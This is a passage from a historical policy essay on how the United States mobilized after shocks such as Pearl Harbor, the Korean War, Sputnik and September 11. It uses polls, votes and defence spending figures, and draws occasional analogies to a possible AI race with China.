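The country had seen both an identified attacker and American deaths a few weeks before Pearl Harbor, so these alone do not explain the consensus that followed it. On 17 October 1941 a German submarine torpedoed the destroyer *Kearny* and killed eleven sailors. On 31 October another sank the *Reuben James*, killing about a hundred. The deaths may have moved opinion somewhat. Gallup (1941) found that support for letting American merchant ships carry war materials to Britain rose from 46% in mid-October to 61% in the last week of the month, between the two attacks. Yet in November the House voted only 212 to 194 to let armed merchant ships sail into the war zone.

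Both destroyers had been helping to protect Atlantic convoys, so each side could use the sailors' deaths to support its argument. Interventionists blamed Germany, and their opponents blamed Roosevelt for sending the ships into danger. The Pacific fleet was at anchor in an American harbour on a Sunday morning when Japan attacked. This made it much harder to blame Roosevelt's policy in the Atlantic, although some critics later accused him of provoking Japan. An incident at an American AI company would be more like the attacks on the destroyers, since critics would have somebody at home to blame.

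The attack also undermined the isolationists' case. As the National WWII Museum's *The Great Debate* explains, they regarded the war as a dispute between foreign nations and believed that strong defences and two oceans would keep Americans safe. Japan had attacked across the Pacific despite those defences. But most isolationists had supported rearmament because they were willing to fight if the United States was attacked, so they could support going to war in December 1941 without abandoning that position.

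All this applied to Japan, but the two-year argument had been mainly about Germany, which Roosevelt's request to Congress on 8 December did not mention. Germany declared war on the United States on 11 December, and Congress declared war on Germany the same day, by 88 to 0 in the Senate and 393 to 0 in the House. So many people already wanted Germany defeated that Roosevelt might have obtained a declaration anyway, but Hitler's declaration of war meant he did not have to argue for one.

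### How much of the mobilization came earlier

Scholars disagree about how much the attack on Pearl Harbor itself contributed to support for mobilization. The encyclopedia article *World War II Mobilization 1939-1943* says that Roosevelt's early efforts were hampered partly by the lack of a specific crisis to unify opinion, and that the attack brought a full national effort. In *In Time of War*, the political scientist Adam Berinsky uses surveys that scholars had rarely used for sixty years and concludes that the attack did not significantly change public opinion. Support for intervention had already risen, he argues, in response to how political leaders described the war.

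Budget figures support part of Berinsky's case. National defence spending rose from 1.7% of GDP in the fiscal year that ended in June 1940 to 5.6% in the next, according to the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. In dollars it almost quadrupled, from $1.7 billion to $6.4 billion, before any attack. Congress had also committed far more than had yet been spent. *Time* reported in spring 1941 that the United States had voted some $26 billion for its own defence and for aid to democracies.

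Before Pearl Harbor, the government had already begun to compel firms. In March 1941 the Office of Production Management ordered aluminium producers to give preference to defence orders, and over the following months it put steel, copper, rubber and other materials under similar controls. In July Roosevelt told the War and Navy Departments to work out what it would take to exceed the munitions of the country's potential enemies. The army's response, the Victory Plan, came very close to the number of soldiers it eventually needed. According to a government history of the war administration, reproduced by ibiblio, mobilization after Pearl Harbor largely required only expanding and refining administrative machinery built since May 1940. In Kingdon's terms, the attack opened a policy window when the policies had already been developed.

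The scale of mobilization after Pearl Harbor is hard to explain as a continuation of the earlier buildup. Defence spending reached 17.8% of GDP in the year to June 1942 and 37.0% the year after. Some of that rise would have happened without the attack, because money Congress voted in early 1941 would have reached factories in 1942 anyway. But Roosevelt couldn't get car production cut in July 1941, so it is hard to see how he could have devoted more than a third of the economy to defence in peacetime.

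Berinsky's claim is also stronger for what the public wanted from the war than for what it would agree to do. By October 1941, 70% thought that defeating Germany mattered more than keeping out of the war. In the same month, 53% opposed letting the army send draftees to any part of the world, which defeating Germany would almost certainly require. Members of Congress changed their votes more than the public changed its aims. The House, which had only narrowly voted to keep the army together in August, voted almost unanimously for war in December. Berinsky, quoted by MIT Political Science in 2026, allows that major attacks affected support for wars, though he thinks that support mostly followed domestic political conflict.

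The fall of France produced much of what people credit to Pearl Harbor: the spending, the new offices and, with difficulty, a limited draft. Pearl Harbor made fighting acceptable, along with the sacrifices Roosevelt had not dared to ask of civilians.

### Korea and the plan that was waiting

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, several years earlier than most American officials had expected. Truman announced the test on 23 September. This was a capability shock without an attack, since a rival had matched the most important American weapon but had not used it.

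Washington's response was serious but cost little at first. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue and asked the State and Defense Departments to review American strategy. In April he received the result, NSC-68, a secret paper by a group led by Paul Nitze of the State Department. NSC-68 argued that the Soviet Union sought to dominate the world and that the United States needed to build up its military rapidly. It gave no cost, although some of the officials involved expected to need around $40 billion a year, three times the existing defence budget. Truman did not approve it. He asked for cost estimates and continued to plan for a budget of about $13 billion. Defence took 4.9% of GDP in the fiscal year before the Soviet test was announced and 5.0% in the year of the announcement.

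North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. Truman sent American forces under United Nations authority, without asking Congress for a declaration of war. In July, 78% of Americans approved, according to the Gallup polls collected by David Moore in *Support for War on Terrorism Rivals Support for WWII*. Truman adopted NSC-68 at the end of September. Dean Acheson, his Secretary of State, later wrote that he doubted the government could have carried it out without the attack on South Korea. The invasion hit no American territory, but American soldiers were fighting within days, and many officials assumed that Moscow had ordered the attack.

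Congress passed the Defense Production Act in early September, less than eleven weeks after the invasion of South Korea. The act revived many of the powers of the Second War Powers Act without requiring a declared war. It gave the President powers over contracts and materials, and let him offer loans and guaranteed purchases to companies that expanded production. Congress also gave Truman control of prices and wages, which he had not requested, because shoppers who remembered World War II had started to hoard.

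Public support for the war did not last nearly as long as these laws. Until November 1950, about two-thirds of Americans opposed pulling the troops out. Then Chinese forces, which had entered the war in October, drove the Americans back. By January 1951, six months after that first 78%, about two-thirds favoured withdrawal and 49% called the war a mistake, while 38% did not. Opinion then moved with events at the front. In the summer, when the fighting had stabilized, respondents rejected a pull-out by 51% to 29%, but they wavered about the war itself for another two years.

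Mobilization continued to grow while public opinion wavered. Defence spending rose from 7.4% of GDP in fiscal 1951 to 14.2% in 1953, and three years after the armistice it was still 10%, twice its prewar share. In June 1951 the House extended the draft by 339 votes to 41, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Draft Law Passes House Vote, Now On Truman Desk*. Mobilization probably kept its support because people who thought Korea was the wrong war could still want stronger forces against the Soviet Union, and China's intervention made that danger look worse. A surge of public support for a war can therefore end within months without ending a military buildup that people support because of a larger, older fear.

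Compulsory economic measures proved less durable than spending. Truman froze wages and prices in January 1951, but Congress weakened the controls that summer and let them lapse in 1953. In April 1952 he seized the steel mills to prevent a strike, without authorization from Congress. The steel companies sued, as the AI companies in *AI 2027* do not, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had no authority to seize the mills.

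The table sets out both cases on the four-step scale, with spending as a share of GDP in the fiscal year shown.

| | Fall of France to Pearl Harbor | After Pearl Harbor | Soviet test to June 1950 | After the invasion of South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Offices** | Advisory commission, Office of Production Management | War Production Board | Strategy review | Office of Defense Mobilization |
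| **2. Spending** | 5.6% (1941) | 37.0% (1943) | 5.0% (1950) | 14.2% (1953) |
| **3. Crash programme** | Tax breaks for munitions factories | Contracts without competitive bids | Hydrogen bomb only | Loans and guaranteed purchases for new capacity |
| **4. Compulsion** | Limited draft, priority orders for materials | Draft for the duration, rationing, no new civilian cars | A draft law that the army had stopped using | Draft, priority orders, temporary wage and price controls |

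Neither the fall of France in 1940 nor the Soviet atomic test in 1949 harmed Americans directly, but the first led Congress to vote billions of dollars and a draft, while the second barely changed the defence budget. In 1940 people could watch Germany conquer one country after another, and 65% of those with an opinion expected it to attack the United States sooner or later if England and France fell. In 1949 Americans learned that a rival had a new weapon but did not see it used. A President and a few advisers could respond by starting the hydrogen bomb programme with very little public argument, much as Roosevelt had started work on the atomic bomb.

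## Sputnik and Apollo: reaction to a rival's demonstration

Americans had only Truman's word for the Soviet atomic test of 1949, but they could detect Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, themselves. The Soviet Union launched it on 4 October 1957. The 184-pound (83 kg) metal sphere passed over the United States and sent out a radio signal that receivers on the ground could easily pick up. It hurt nobody, but a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could perhaps also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city.

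Of the historical cases, Sputnik is the most like a Chinese lead in AI. A rival had demonstrated a technology with civilian and military uses, in a field where most Americans assumed they were ahead. The public was calmer than Washington, and the decision to go to the Moon came three and a half years after the launch, under another president. Commentators who announce a "Sputnik moment" in AI usually have a different story in mind, in which a frightened public demanded action and the government responded by going to the Moon.

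### Who was alarmed

*American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958), the record of a meeting a year after Sputnik's launch, collects several early polls. In one, by the Opinion Research Corporation, 13% of Americans believed their country had fallen dangerously behind. Another 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level with the Soviet Union. Gallup found that only half of the people it asked in Washington and Chicago saw Sputnik as a blow to American prestige. In Minnesota, 65% thought the United States could launch its own satellite within 30 days, but it took almost four months.

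*Eisenhower for Our Time*, a 2024 history of Dwight Eisenhower's presidency, reports similar results from a survey by the pollster Claude Robinson. The survey found that 95% of Americans had heard of Sputnik, but 40% had dismissed it without serious thought.

Some of this calm probably came from ignorance. In a Baltimore survey, 60% had heard of earth satellites but only about 17% had a realistic idea of what one was, and neither share changed much after weeks of newspaper coverage. People were also less relaxed about missiles than about the satellite. Gallup soon found that half the country believed the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets, according to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik*. By early 1958, more than a third thought Soviet rockets could wipe out most American cities within hours. Without a matching poll from before the launch, we can't tell how much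 of this fear was new.

Sputnik didn't rally the country behind its President. John Mueller counted it among the events that could produce a rally, but Eisenhower's approval in Gallup's polls fell from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November. The fight over desegregating schools in Little Rock, Arkansas, and a weakening economy explain part of the fall. Robinson concluded that all of it came before Sputnik, which would mean that approval stopped falling after the launch but didn't rise.

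Washington reacted differently. The *New York Times* gave the launch a three-row headline, while the *Milwaukee Sentinel* put a short article on page three. The social psychologist Donald Michael told the 1958 meeting that Americans in general had reacted more like the Milwaukee paper. He thought any trauma had been in Washington, where politicians took their cue from the press and both overestimated how upset everyone else was. Eisenhower seems to have made the same mistake. On 7 November he told his National Security Council he had information that fear had "pervaded the population".

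Historians have long disagreed about whether Sputnik caused a public panic. Robert Divine, in *The Sputnik Challenge*, treats the public's fear as real and blames Eisenhower for failing to calm it, but thinks he was right to refuse drastic measures. Yanek Mieczkowski replies that the vast majority of Americans did not panic, and that politicians and journalists created the crisis. Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, has described the mood both ways. In *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, he wrote that only the word "hysteria" began to capture it and that the launch had a "Pearl Harbor" effect on public opinion. In a 2017 interview for Scientific American's *Sputnik Moments*, he said that people at first found the satellite exciting rather than frightening, and that serious concern took another two months to develop.

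The early polls support Mieczkowski's account of October, but they are weaker evidence against Divine's account of the winter, because by then Americans had more to worry about than the first satellite.

### How one launch became a crisis

On 3 November the Soviets launched Sputnik 2, which weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog. On 6 December the United States tried to launch a three-and-a-half-pound satellite on a navy rocket called Vanguard. The rocket rose a few feet, fell back and exploded in front of television cameras. One headline called it "Flopnik". Launius compares the two Sputniks and the Vanguard failure to three strikes in baseball, so on his account the alarm had to build up over several events.

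The press had already reacted before Sputnik 2 was launched. In October, *Newsweek* threw out 1.3 million printed covers about Detroit's new cars so it could run one about Sputnik. After Sputnik 2, *Life* published "The Case for Being Panicky".

Democrats also saw a political opportunity. Senator Stuart Symington called the satellite proof of growing Communist superiority in missiles and blamed Eisenhower's cost-cutting. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, opened hearings on 25 November. They lasted six weeks and produced more than 1,300 pages of testimony from 73 witnesses, according to NASA's *60 years ago*. Johnson and Symington both hoped to win the 1960 Democratic presidential nomination. Symington wanted the full committee to hold the hearings, but Johnson arranged for his own subcommittee to hold them. He took a bipartisan tone, partly to make Symington look partisan. Launius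 adds that Democrats were now using the same line of attack that Republicans had used for years against Truman over Communist victories in China and Korea.

In Brody's account of rallies, opponents hold back criticism while the President knows far more than they do. Eisenhower had that advantage after Sputnik, but his opponents criticized him anyway. They could see Sputnik's orbit for themselves, and since no American troops were in danger, they ran little risk of seeming disloyal.

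Scientists disagreed about what the country should do. *Sputnik Moments* (Wang, 2015) reports that the physicist Edward Teller called Sputnik "worse than Pearl Harbor" and wanted a vast expansion of the nuclear arsenal. More moderate scientists thought that the balance of military power had not changed but that American science and education needed more support. Eisenhower sided with the moderates when he appointed one of their leaders, James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his first full-time science adviser.

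The other source of alarm was a secret report that the government had ordered before Sputnik. In April 1957 Eisenhower's National Security Council authorized a study of a $40 billion proposal for shelters against nuclear attack. More than ninety people worked on it, at first under H. Rowan Gaither of the Ford Foundation, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Gaither report, which reached the council on 7 November, went well beyond shelters. It concluded that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground, and it recommended raising the planned number of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) from 80 to 600. Its most urgent measures would cost an extra $3–5 billion a year for five years, and a national system of fallout shelters would cost more than $20 billion on top of that.

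The report leaked within weeks. In December the *Washington Post* published a summary saying that the report portrayed the country "in the gravest danger in its history". The full text remained secret until 1973, so the public could not check the evidence behind this alarming account.

### Why Eisenhower refused

Eisenhower had several reasons to think the Gaither panel was wrong. The best was a set of secret photographs of the Soviet Union, which American U-2 spy planes had been taking since 1956. They showed that the Soviets were still testing their long-range missiles, with no sign that they were preparing to deploy them. Neither the public nor most of the panel knew about the flights.

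He also doubted that more missiles would help. The first American ICBMs used liquid fuel, which crews had to load just before launch, and the air force was already working on a solid-fuelled replacement. Missiles ordered in large numbers in 1958 would soon have been obsolete.

Eisenhower also believed that heavy spending and government controls could turn the United States into a "garrison state" and damage the way of life it was trying to defend. He told his council that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the panel's whole programme, whatever it did to their people. Cost alone doesn't fully explain his resistance, though, because budget officials calculated that the government could pay for the most urgent measures over five years and still run a surplus. The shelters would have produced a deficit of $19 billion.

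In public Eisenhower was much less persuasive. At a press conference five days after the launch, he said the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", but admitted that he wished the country were further ahead in missiles. Two national speeches in November did little to change the coverage. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, suggested revealing that the United States could photograph Soviet territory. Eisenhower refused, because doing so would have endangered the reconnaissance flights and meant admitting that they violated Soviet airspace.

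A popular president with a military reputation, good intelligence and firm views could keep the response small but not stop it. Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC-68, also worked on the Gaither report, but this time no invasion followed to win over a reluctant president.

### What the government did, and what it had already planned

| | **Result** | **Position before the launch** |
|---|---|---|
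| **Science adviser** | Killian's appointment, November 1957 | A scientific committee already advised a less senior office |
| **Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA)** | Founded 7 February 1958, with an initial $520 million | The army, navy and air force ran competing missile and space projects |
| **National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA)** | Law of 29 July 1958; opened 1 October with a budget of about $100 million a year from its predecessor | An aeronautics agency had existed since 1915, but Eisenhower had no plan for a civilian space agency |
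| **National Defense Education Act** | Law of 2 September 1958; the administration proposed $1.6 billion over four years | Eisenhower had decided to promote mathematics and science teaching |
| **Defence budget** | About $2 billion more, on top of roughly $40 billion | Several large missile programmes were under way |
| **National fallout shelters** | No large programme | Civil defence officials had asked for $40 billion |

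The Education Act is the clearest case of an existing policy idea that needed a political opportunity. Eisenhower had tried for two years to get federal money for school buildings, but the bills had become entangled with amendments on desegregation. His education secretary, Marion Folsom, later recalled that the two of them decided before Sputnik to emphasize mathematics and science instead. The satellite then gave members of Congress a reason to vote for an education bill labelled as a defence act. The House still removed Eisenhower's proposed 10,000 scholarships a year and put the money into student loans. The act passed by comfortable majorities that were well short of unanimous, 66 to 15 in the Senate and 212 to 85 in the House.

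The shock itself had more to do with the creation of NASA. As late as February 1958, Eisenhower wanted to leave the space program to the Defense Department, and told Republican leaders that he didn't think the country had an enemy on the Moon. Senators had proposed bills to give the program to the Atomic Energy Commission or a new department of science, and Johnson had created a Senate committee on space and put himself in charge of it. Killian and his colleagues persuaded Eisenhower that a civilian agency would be better for research. He sent Congress a bill in April, conceded the advisory council Johnson wanted, and signed the law by the end of July.

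Eisenhower also used the alarm for his own purposes. Wang points out that in 1958 he pushed through a law that strengthened the defence secretary against the separate services, which he partly blamed for the growing defence budget. He brought Killian's moderates into arms control too, where they helped start the long negotiations that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Sputnik therefore gave some influence to people who wanted restraint, although it is usually remembered as the start of a race.

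The extra defence money was about 5% of the existing budget. Defence spending fell from 10% of GDP in 1956 to 9% in 1960, whereas its share of GDP had nearly tripled after the invasion of South Korea. Even the modest programme of 1958 depended on an agreement that predated Sputnik. Moderates in both parties already accepted that the Soviet Union was an enemy and that Washington should pay to compete with it. Wang credits this Cold War consensus with making the new institutions possible.

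### The missile gap

Sputnik showed that the Soviets had a more powerful rocket than expected. Many Americans wrongly inferred a "missile gap," in which the Soviets had, or would soon have, far more working missiles than the United States.

The mistake was understandable. Soviet engineers needed a huge rocket partly because they had not learned to make their equipment small and light. Their warheads were too bulky for the rocket, and they couldn't be sure of hitting a target. Eisenhower knew they were at most a few months ahead in developing ICBMs, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was glad to encourage the mistake. He told the *New York Times* that only the technically ignorant could still doubt Soviet missiles now that a satellite was up.

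The belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles lasted almost four years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960 and narrowly won the presidency. In the summer of 1961, pictures from the new American spy satellites confirmed that the United States was ahead, but the belief had already helped to set American plans. Divine's *The Sputnik Challenge* argues, according to the OSA Archivum's catalogue summary, that Eisenhower's failure to reassure people defeated his effort to limit military spending and produced "a real missile gap in reverse". By 1967 the United States had 1,000 of the solid-fuelled missiles.

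Sputnik was not the only cause of that build-up. The air force had its own reasons to want missiles, and its intelligence estimates were consistently too high. But Sputnik made the estimates believable to people who could not see the evidence, and Democrats had good reason to repeat them.

A Chinese AI demonstration could mislead people in a similar way. A laboratory that produces one remarkable system has not necessarily built the data centres to run it widely, or put it to military use. Researchers could test the system only if China released it. Such tests, which were impossible with Soviet missiles, should correct some errors quickly. If China kept the system secret, an American president who knew from spies that the Chinese lead was imaginary might face Eisenhower's choice between protecting the source and calming the country.

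### Why the Moon needed more than Sputnik

When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the United States had a space agency but no commitment to land anyone on the Moon. He had declined to fund a landing, and Kennedy was not eager either. In March Kennedy gave NASA more money for large rockets but put off a decision on the Apollo spacecraft, which was meant to take astronauts beyond Earth orbit.

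On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the earth. Five days later about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained and armed by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. After these two humiliations, Kennedy sent Johnson, now his Vice President, a memo on 20 April asking whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

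A Moon landing was attractive because it was difficult enough to reduce the Soviets' head start. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised that it would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as any they had shown. NASA also had a plan ready, because a committee had worked out in February how to land people on the Moon within the decade, at an estimated cost of $7 billion. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a landing before 1970, and Congress approved the first instalment of funding that summer with little opposition.

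The Bay of Pigs came so soon after Gagarin's flight that its contribution to the Apollo decision is hard to judge. Kennedy's attitude clearly mattered. Mieczkowski thinks he was somewhat indifferent to space and that his competitiveness may have driven the decision, as The Space Review's *Eisenhower’s Sputnik Moment* reports. A White House recording from November 1962 supports this view, with Kennedy telling the head of NASA that he is "not that interested in space" and that the point is to beat the Russians. Eisenhower had faced a similar Soviet lead and refused to race, and he opposed Kennedy's plan from retirement, so the same kind of shock had very different results under the two presidents.

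The public did not demand Apollo. In May 1961, just before Kennedy's speech, Gallup asked whether the country should spend an estimated $40 billion to send a man to the Moon; 33% said yes and 58% said no. Through most of the 1960s, polls found that a majority did not think the programme was worth its cost. The main exception came around the landing in July 1969.

Yet NASA's budget rose from just under $1 billion for 1961 to more than $5 billion for 1964, and its share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966. Congress could fund a program that most voters thought too expensive because few of them disliked it enough to punish anyone for it. Apollo required no draft or rationing, and it brought contracts and jobs to many districts. Kennedy's assassination in 1963 also made it awkward to abandon the deadline he had set.

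Eisenhower's response to Sputnik consisted of new offices and a fairly small amount of extra spending. Apollo reached the third step of the four-step scale, at least in its deadline and its tolerance of cost, but only within one agency and its contractors. Neither required the government to compel firms or people in any new way. Kennedy was also less committed than the legend suggests. In September 1963 he proposed at the United Nations that the Americans and Soviets go to the Moon together. NASA's share of the federal budget was already falling three years before the landing, and by the mid-1970s it was about 1%.

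## September 11: near-unanimous votes without economic mobilization

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, the Islamist group led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people in New York, in Pennsylvania and at the Pentagon. Sputnik and Gagarin's flight had killed no Americans, whereas this attack killed more people than Pearl Harbor, and the government soon identified the attackers. If a deadly attack on American soil is enough to produce a mobilization like that of 1942, this one should have done so. Congress voted for war with a single dissenter, as it had in 1941, but most Americans gave up very little.

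### The warnings

The most prominent warning before the attack came from the U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century, known as the Hart-Rudman commission after its leaders, former senators Gary Hart (a Democrat) and Warren Rudman (a Republican). In 1999 it had predicted that attacks would probably kill Americans on American soil, possibly in large numbers. Its *Road Map for National Security*, published in January 2001, recommended an independent National Homeland Security Agency. A Senate subcommittee discussed the report in April, at its third hearing on terrorism and homeland defence in a year, according to the U.S. Senate transcript. One congressman introduced a bill to create the agency, but neither chamber had voted on it by September.

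Other proposals had fared no better. A count published on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy found that 268 of the recommendations made before the attacks for reforming the intelligence agencies, or 79%, had produced no action. Only 35 had been fully carried out, and most of those were suggestions to study the problem further.

Before the attacks, the public was hardly thinking about terrorism. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, says that as far as the commission could tell, no polling organization asked about terrorism in a major national survey in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001. Terrorism was also not an important topic in the 2000 presidential campaign.

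Al-Qaeda had already bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998 and the destroyer *Cole* in October 2000, when 17 sailors died. President Clinton responded to the embassy bombings with missile strikes, but neither he nor George W. Bush retaliated for the *Cole*. Before September 11, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans, and officials in both administrations regarded a full invasion of Afghanistan, where the group was based, as practically inconceivable. A week before September 11, Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism chief, was still asking his superiors whether al-Qaeda was "a big deal".

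The 9/11 Commission thought that public opinion might have been different if the government had published a full account of al-Qaeda and its plans. That is possible, but the Hart-Rudman commission had published a warning, though a much less specific one, and it changed little. The earlier bombings also count against the idea that a series of moderate shocks will eventually lead to mobilization, because officials could regard each one as more of the ordinary terrorism the country had lived with for decades.

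### The votes and the rally

| Measure | Final votes | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Emergency spending** | 14 September 2001 | 96–0 | 422–0 |
| **Authorization of force** | 14 September 2001 | 98–0 | 420–1 |
| **Aid to airlines** | 21 September 2001 | 96–1 | 356–54 |
| **Patriot Act (surveillance and policing)** | 24–25 October 2001 | 98–1 | 357–66 |
| **Force against Iraq** | 10–11 October 2002 | 77–23 | 296–133 |
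| **Department of Homeland Security** | 13–19 November 2002 | 90–9 | 299–121 |

The Senate took up the first two measures, a spending bill and an authorization for the use of military force, together (Congressional Record, *2001 Emergency Supplemental Appropriations Act*, 2001). The spending bill provided $40 billion. Party leaders negotiated the authorization directly with the White House and skipped the usual committees (Congressional Research Service, *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks*, 2007).

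Even in those three days, congressional leaders narrowed the White House's request. Its draft of 12 September would also have let the President use force to "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression", which could have covered almost anyone. Congress authorized force only against those who, in the President's judgment, had planned, carried out or aided the attacks, or had harboured the people responsible. Barbara Lee, a California Democrat who feared an open-ended war, cast the only vote against it.

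*Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson 2003) breaks down by party the rise in Bush's approval from 51% to 90% in Gallup's polls. A month before the attacks, 89% of Republicans, 53% of independents and 28% of Democrats approved of Bush. By 21 September, the figures were 98%, 91% and 84%. Nearly all the new supporters came from outside his party, which is consistent with Baum's account.

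Hetherington and Nelson attribute the size of the rally to the president's dual role as a party politician who runs the government and as head of state. After a foreign attack, people respond to him mainly as a symbol of the nation. Through 2002 Democrats criticized Bush over the economy, energy and corporate scandals, but their leaders kept supporting his conduct of the war on terrorism, which helped the rally last. Bush's approval took nearly six months to fall to 80%, whereas Kennedy's had dropped almost to its pre-crisis level within six to eight months of the Cuban missile crisis.

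### Old proposals and a new war

The Patriot Act passed six weeks after the attacks, partly because the Justice Department had wanted some of its powers for years. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, for instance, the Clinton administration had asked for wider use of roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one telephone to another. Congress left that expansion out of its 1996 antiterrorism law. The Patriot Act allowed roving wiretaps in intelligence investigations.

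Congress was less united on surveillance than on the use of force. The House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a milder bill, but House leaders replaced it with one closer to what the administration wanted. Most of the 66 members who opposed the final version were Democrats. To reassure doubters, Congress set many of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005.

The agency that the Hart-Rudman commission had proposed took longer to create. The commission had wanted to build it around the existing disaster-relief agency (*Hart-Rudman Calls for Homeland Defense*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, April 2001). Bush at first preferred a small White House office, which he could create without Congress, and did not propose a full department until June 2002. The parties then argued for months over its employees' union rights. A Council on Foreign Relations (2002) task force led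 by Hart and Rudman concluded that the country was still dangerously unprepared for another attack.

Airport security showed a similar pattern. Before the attacks, aviation officials could have strengthened cockpit doors and expanded their no-fly lists, but they considered such measures too costly or disruptive. Afterwards the Senate voted 100 to 0 to make airport screeners federal employees. The House narrowly rejected the bill because many Republicans wanted private firms to keep the work, but it agreed to federal screeners two weeks later. Both parties wanted safer airports, but they still had their usual disagreement about the size of government.

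These laws fit Kingdon's account of a policy window, but the war in Afghanistan fits it less well. Before September the U.S. government had never formally considered an invasion, yet it was bombing the country by 7 October. After a large enough shock, a government seems able to adopt a major policy that hardly anyone had been promoting.

### War without sacrifice

The armed forces remained all-volunteer, although the Pentagon called up reservists and kept some soldiers past the end of their contracts. In January 2003 Charles Rangel, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill to restore the draft. He opposed invading Iraq and wanted to point out that few families bore the burden of war. The House defeated the bill in 2004 by 402 votes to 2, and Rangel voted against it.

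The government borrowed money for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and Congress didn't raise taxes to pay for them. Congress had cut income taxes in June 2001, before the attacks, and it cut taxes again in 2002 and 2003. The 2003 cut came two months after the invasion of Iraq and needed the Vice President's tie-breaking vote in the Senate.

The government also did not convert civilian industry to war production. General Motors, which had stopped making cars in 1942, offered interest-free loans in September 2001 to keep people buying them. Congress gave the airlines $5 billion in cash and offered $10 billion in loan guarantees. Bush encouraged Americans to fly again and take their families to Disney World.

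The federal budget's historical tables show defence spending rising from about 3% of GDP in fiscal 2001 to about 4% in 2005, when American troops were fighting in both Afghanistan and Iraq. It peaked at a little under 5% in 2010. By contrast, defence spending as a share of GDP more than tripled in a single year after the fall of France.

There were good reasons for the difference. Al-Qaeda had no industry or navy for the United States to match, and the 9/11 Commission points out that the hijackers were too few to fill a platoon. In 1942 civilians had to go without new cars because the army needed the steel. In 2001 the government could buy what it needed for the war without taking much from consumers, and it wanted them to spend more because the economy was in recession.

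The case doesn't show that Americans would have refused to make sacrifices, because hardly anyone in power asked them to. A president with 90% approval might have obtained a war tax that autumn, though a poll that Hetherington and Nelson describe gives some reason for doubt. In January 2002 ABC News asked people how much of the time they trusted the government. 69% gave trusting answers when the question mentioned national security and the war on terrorism, but only 38% did when it mentioned the economy, health care, Social Security and education. The poll did not ask about taxes or rationing, but it suggests that trust in the government to fight terrorists didn't extend to its management of the economy.

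Consenting to war powers is different from consenting to economic sacrifice. Most voters give up nothing at the time Congress authorizes force, because volunteers do the fighting and borrowing postpones the cost. War taxes, rationing and conscription affect voters immediately. A crash AI programme might need very large amounts of electricity and computer chips that households and other businesses also want. Its supporters would then need voters to accept economic sacrifice, and September 11 is not evidence that a shock would persuade them to.

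The response to September 11 clearly reached the first two steps of the four-step scale, with new offices and emergency spending. It only partly reached the third, because the government relaxed its rules on surveillance and detention but did not start a crash programme of production. On the fourth step, the government detained suspects without trial and compelled firms to hand over customers' records, but did not conscript civilians or take control of what factories made.

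### From Afghanistan to Iraq

In October 2002 Bush asked for authority to use force against Iraq, which had not carried out the attacks. He argued that its government was hiding weapons of mass destruction and might give them to terrorists. House Democrats voted 126 to 81 against the resolution, although their leader supported it. Senate Democrats voted 29 to 21 for it.

Some of the consensus of 2001 remained in 2002. In January 1991, the Senate had authorized force against Iraq by only 52 votes to 47, even though Iraq had invaded a neighbour. The much larger majority in 2002 suggests that September 11 still made it hard to oppose a war, especially a month before an election. But the consensus for fighting the attackers did not automatically extend to other enemies the President named.

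Public opinion was also dividing along party lines. By early October 2002, 95% of Republicans still approved of Bush, but only 45% of Democrats did. Trust in government had fallen faster, from 64% just after the attacks to near its March 2001 level of 30% by July 2002. Republicans gained seats in both houses that November, but Hetherington and Nelson attribute this almost entirely to Bush's campaigning, since the share of Americans who called themselves Republicans had hardly changed.

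In a CBS News poll reported in *25 years after 9/11, most see a changed country* (2026), about half of Americans said the country would be at least as united after another terrorist attack from overseas as it was in 2001. 40% said it would not, and people who remembered September 11 very well were especially likely to doubt it.

### Authority that outlasted agreement

The 2001 authorization has no expiry date and is still in force. Bomboy (2026), in *Looking Back*, cites a Brown University study that counted at least 22 countries where presidents had acted under it by 2021. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) cites the authorization for operations in Iraq and Syria and for strikes in Nigeria on Christmas Day 2025. The targets in Nigeria belonged to Islamic State, which grew out of an al-Qaeda branch in Iraq that did not exist in September 2001.

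Congress had tried to prevent this kind of expansion when it refused the wider draft. Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, later wrote that minutes before the vote he had also turned down a request to add the words "in the United States". The official record doesn't mention the request. Despite the narrower wording, the administration came to cite the authorization, which its lawyers read broadly, as a legal basis for electronic surveillance without warrants from the special court that normally approves it.

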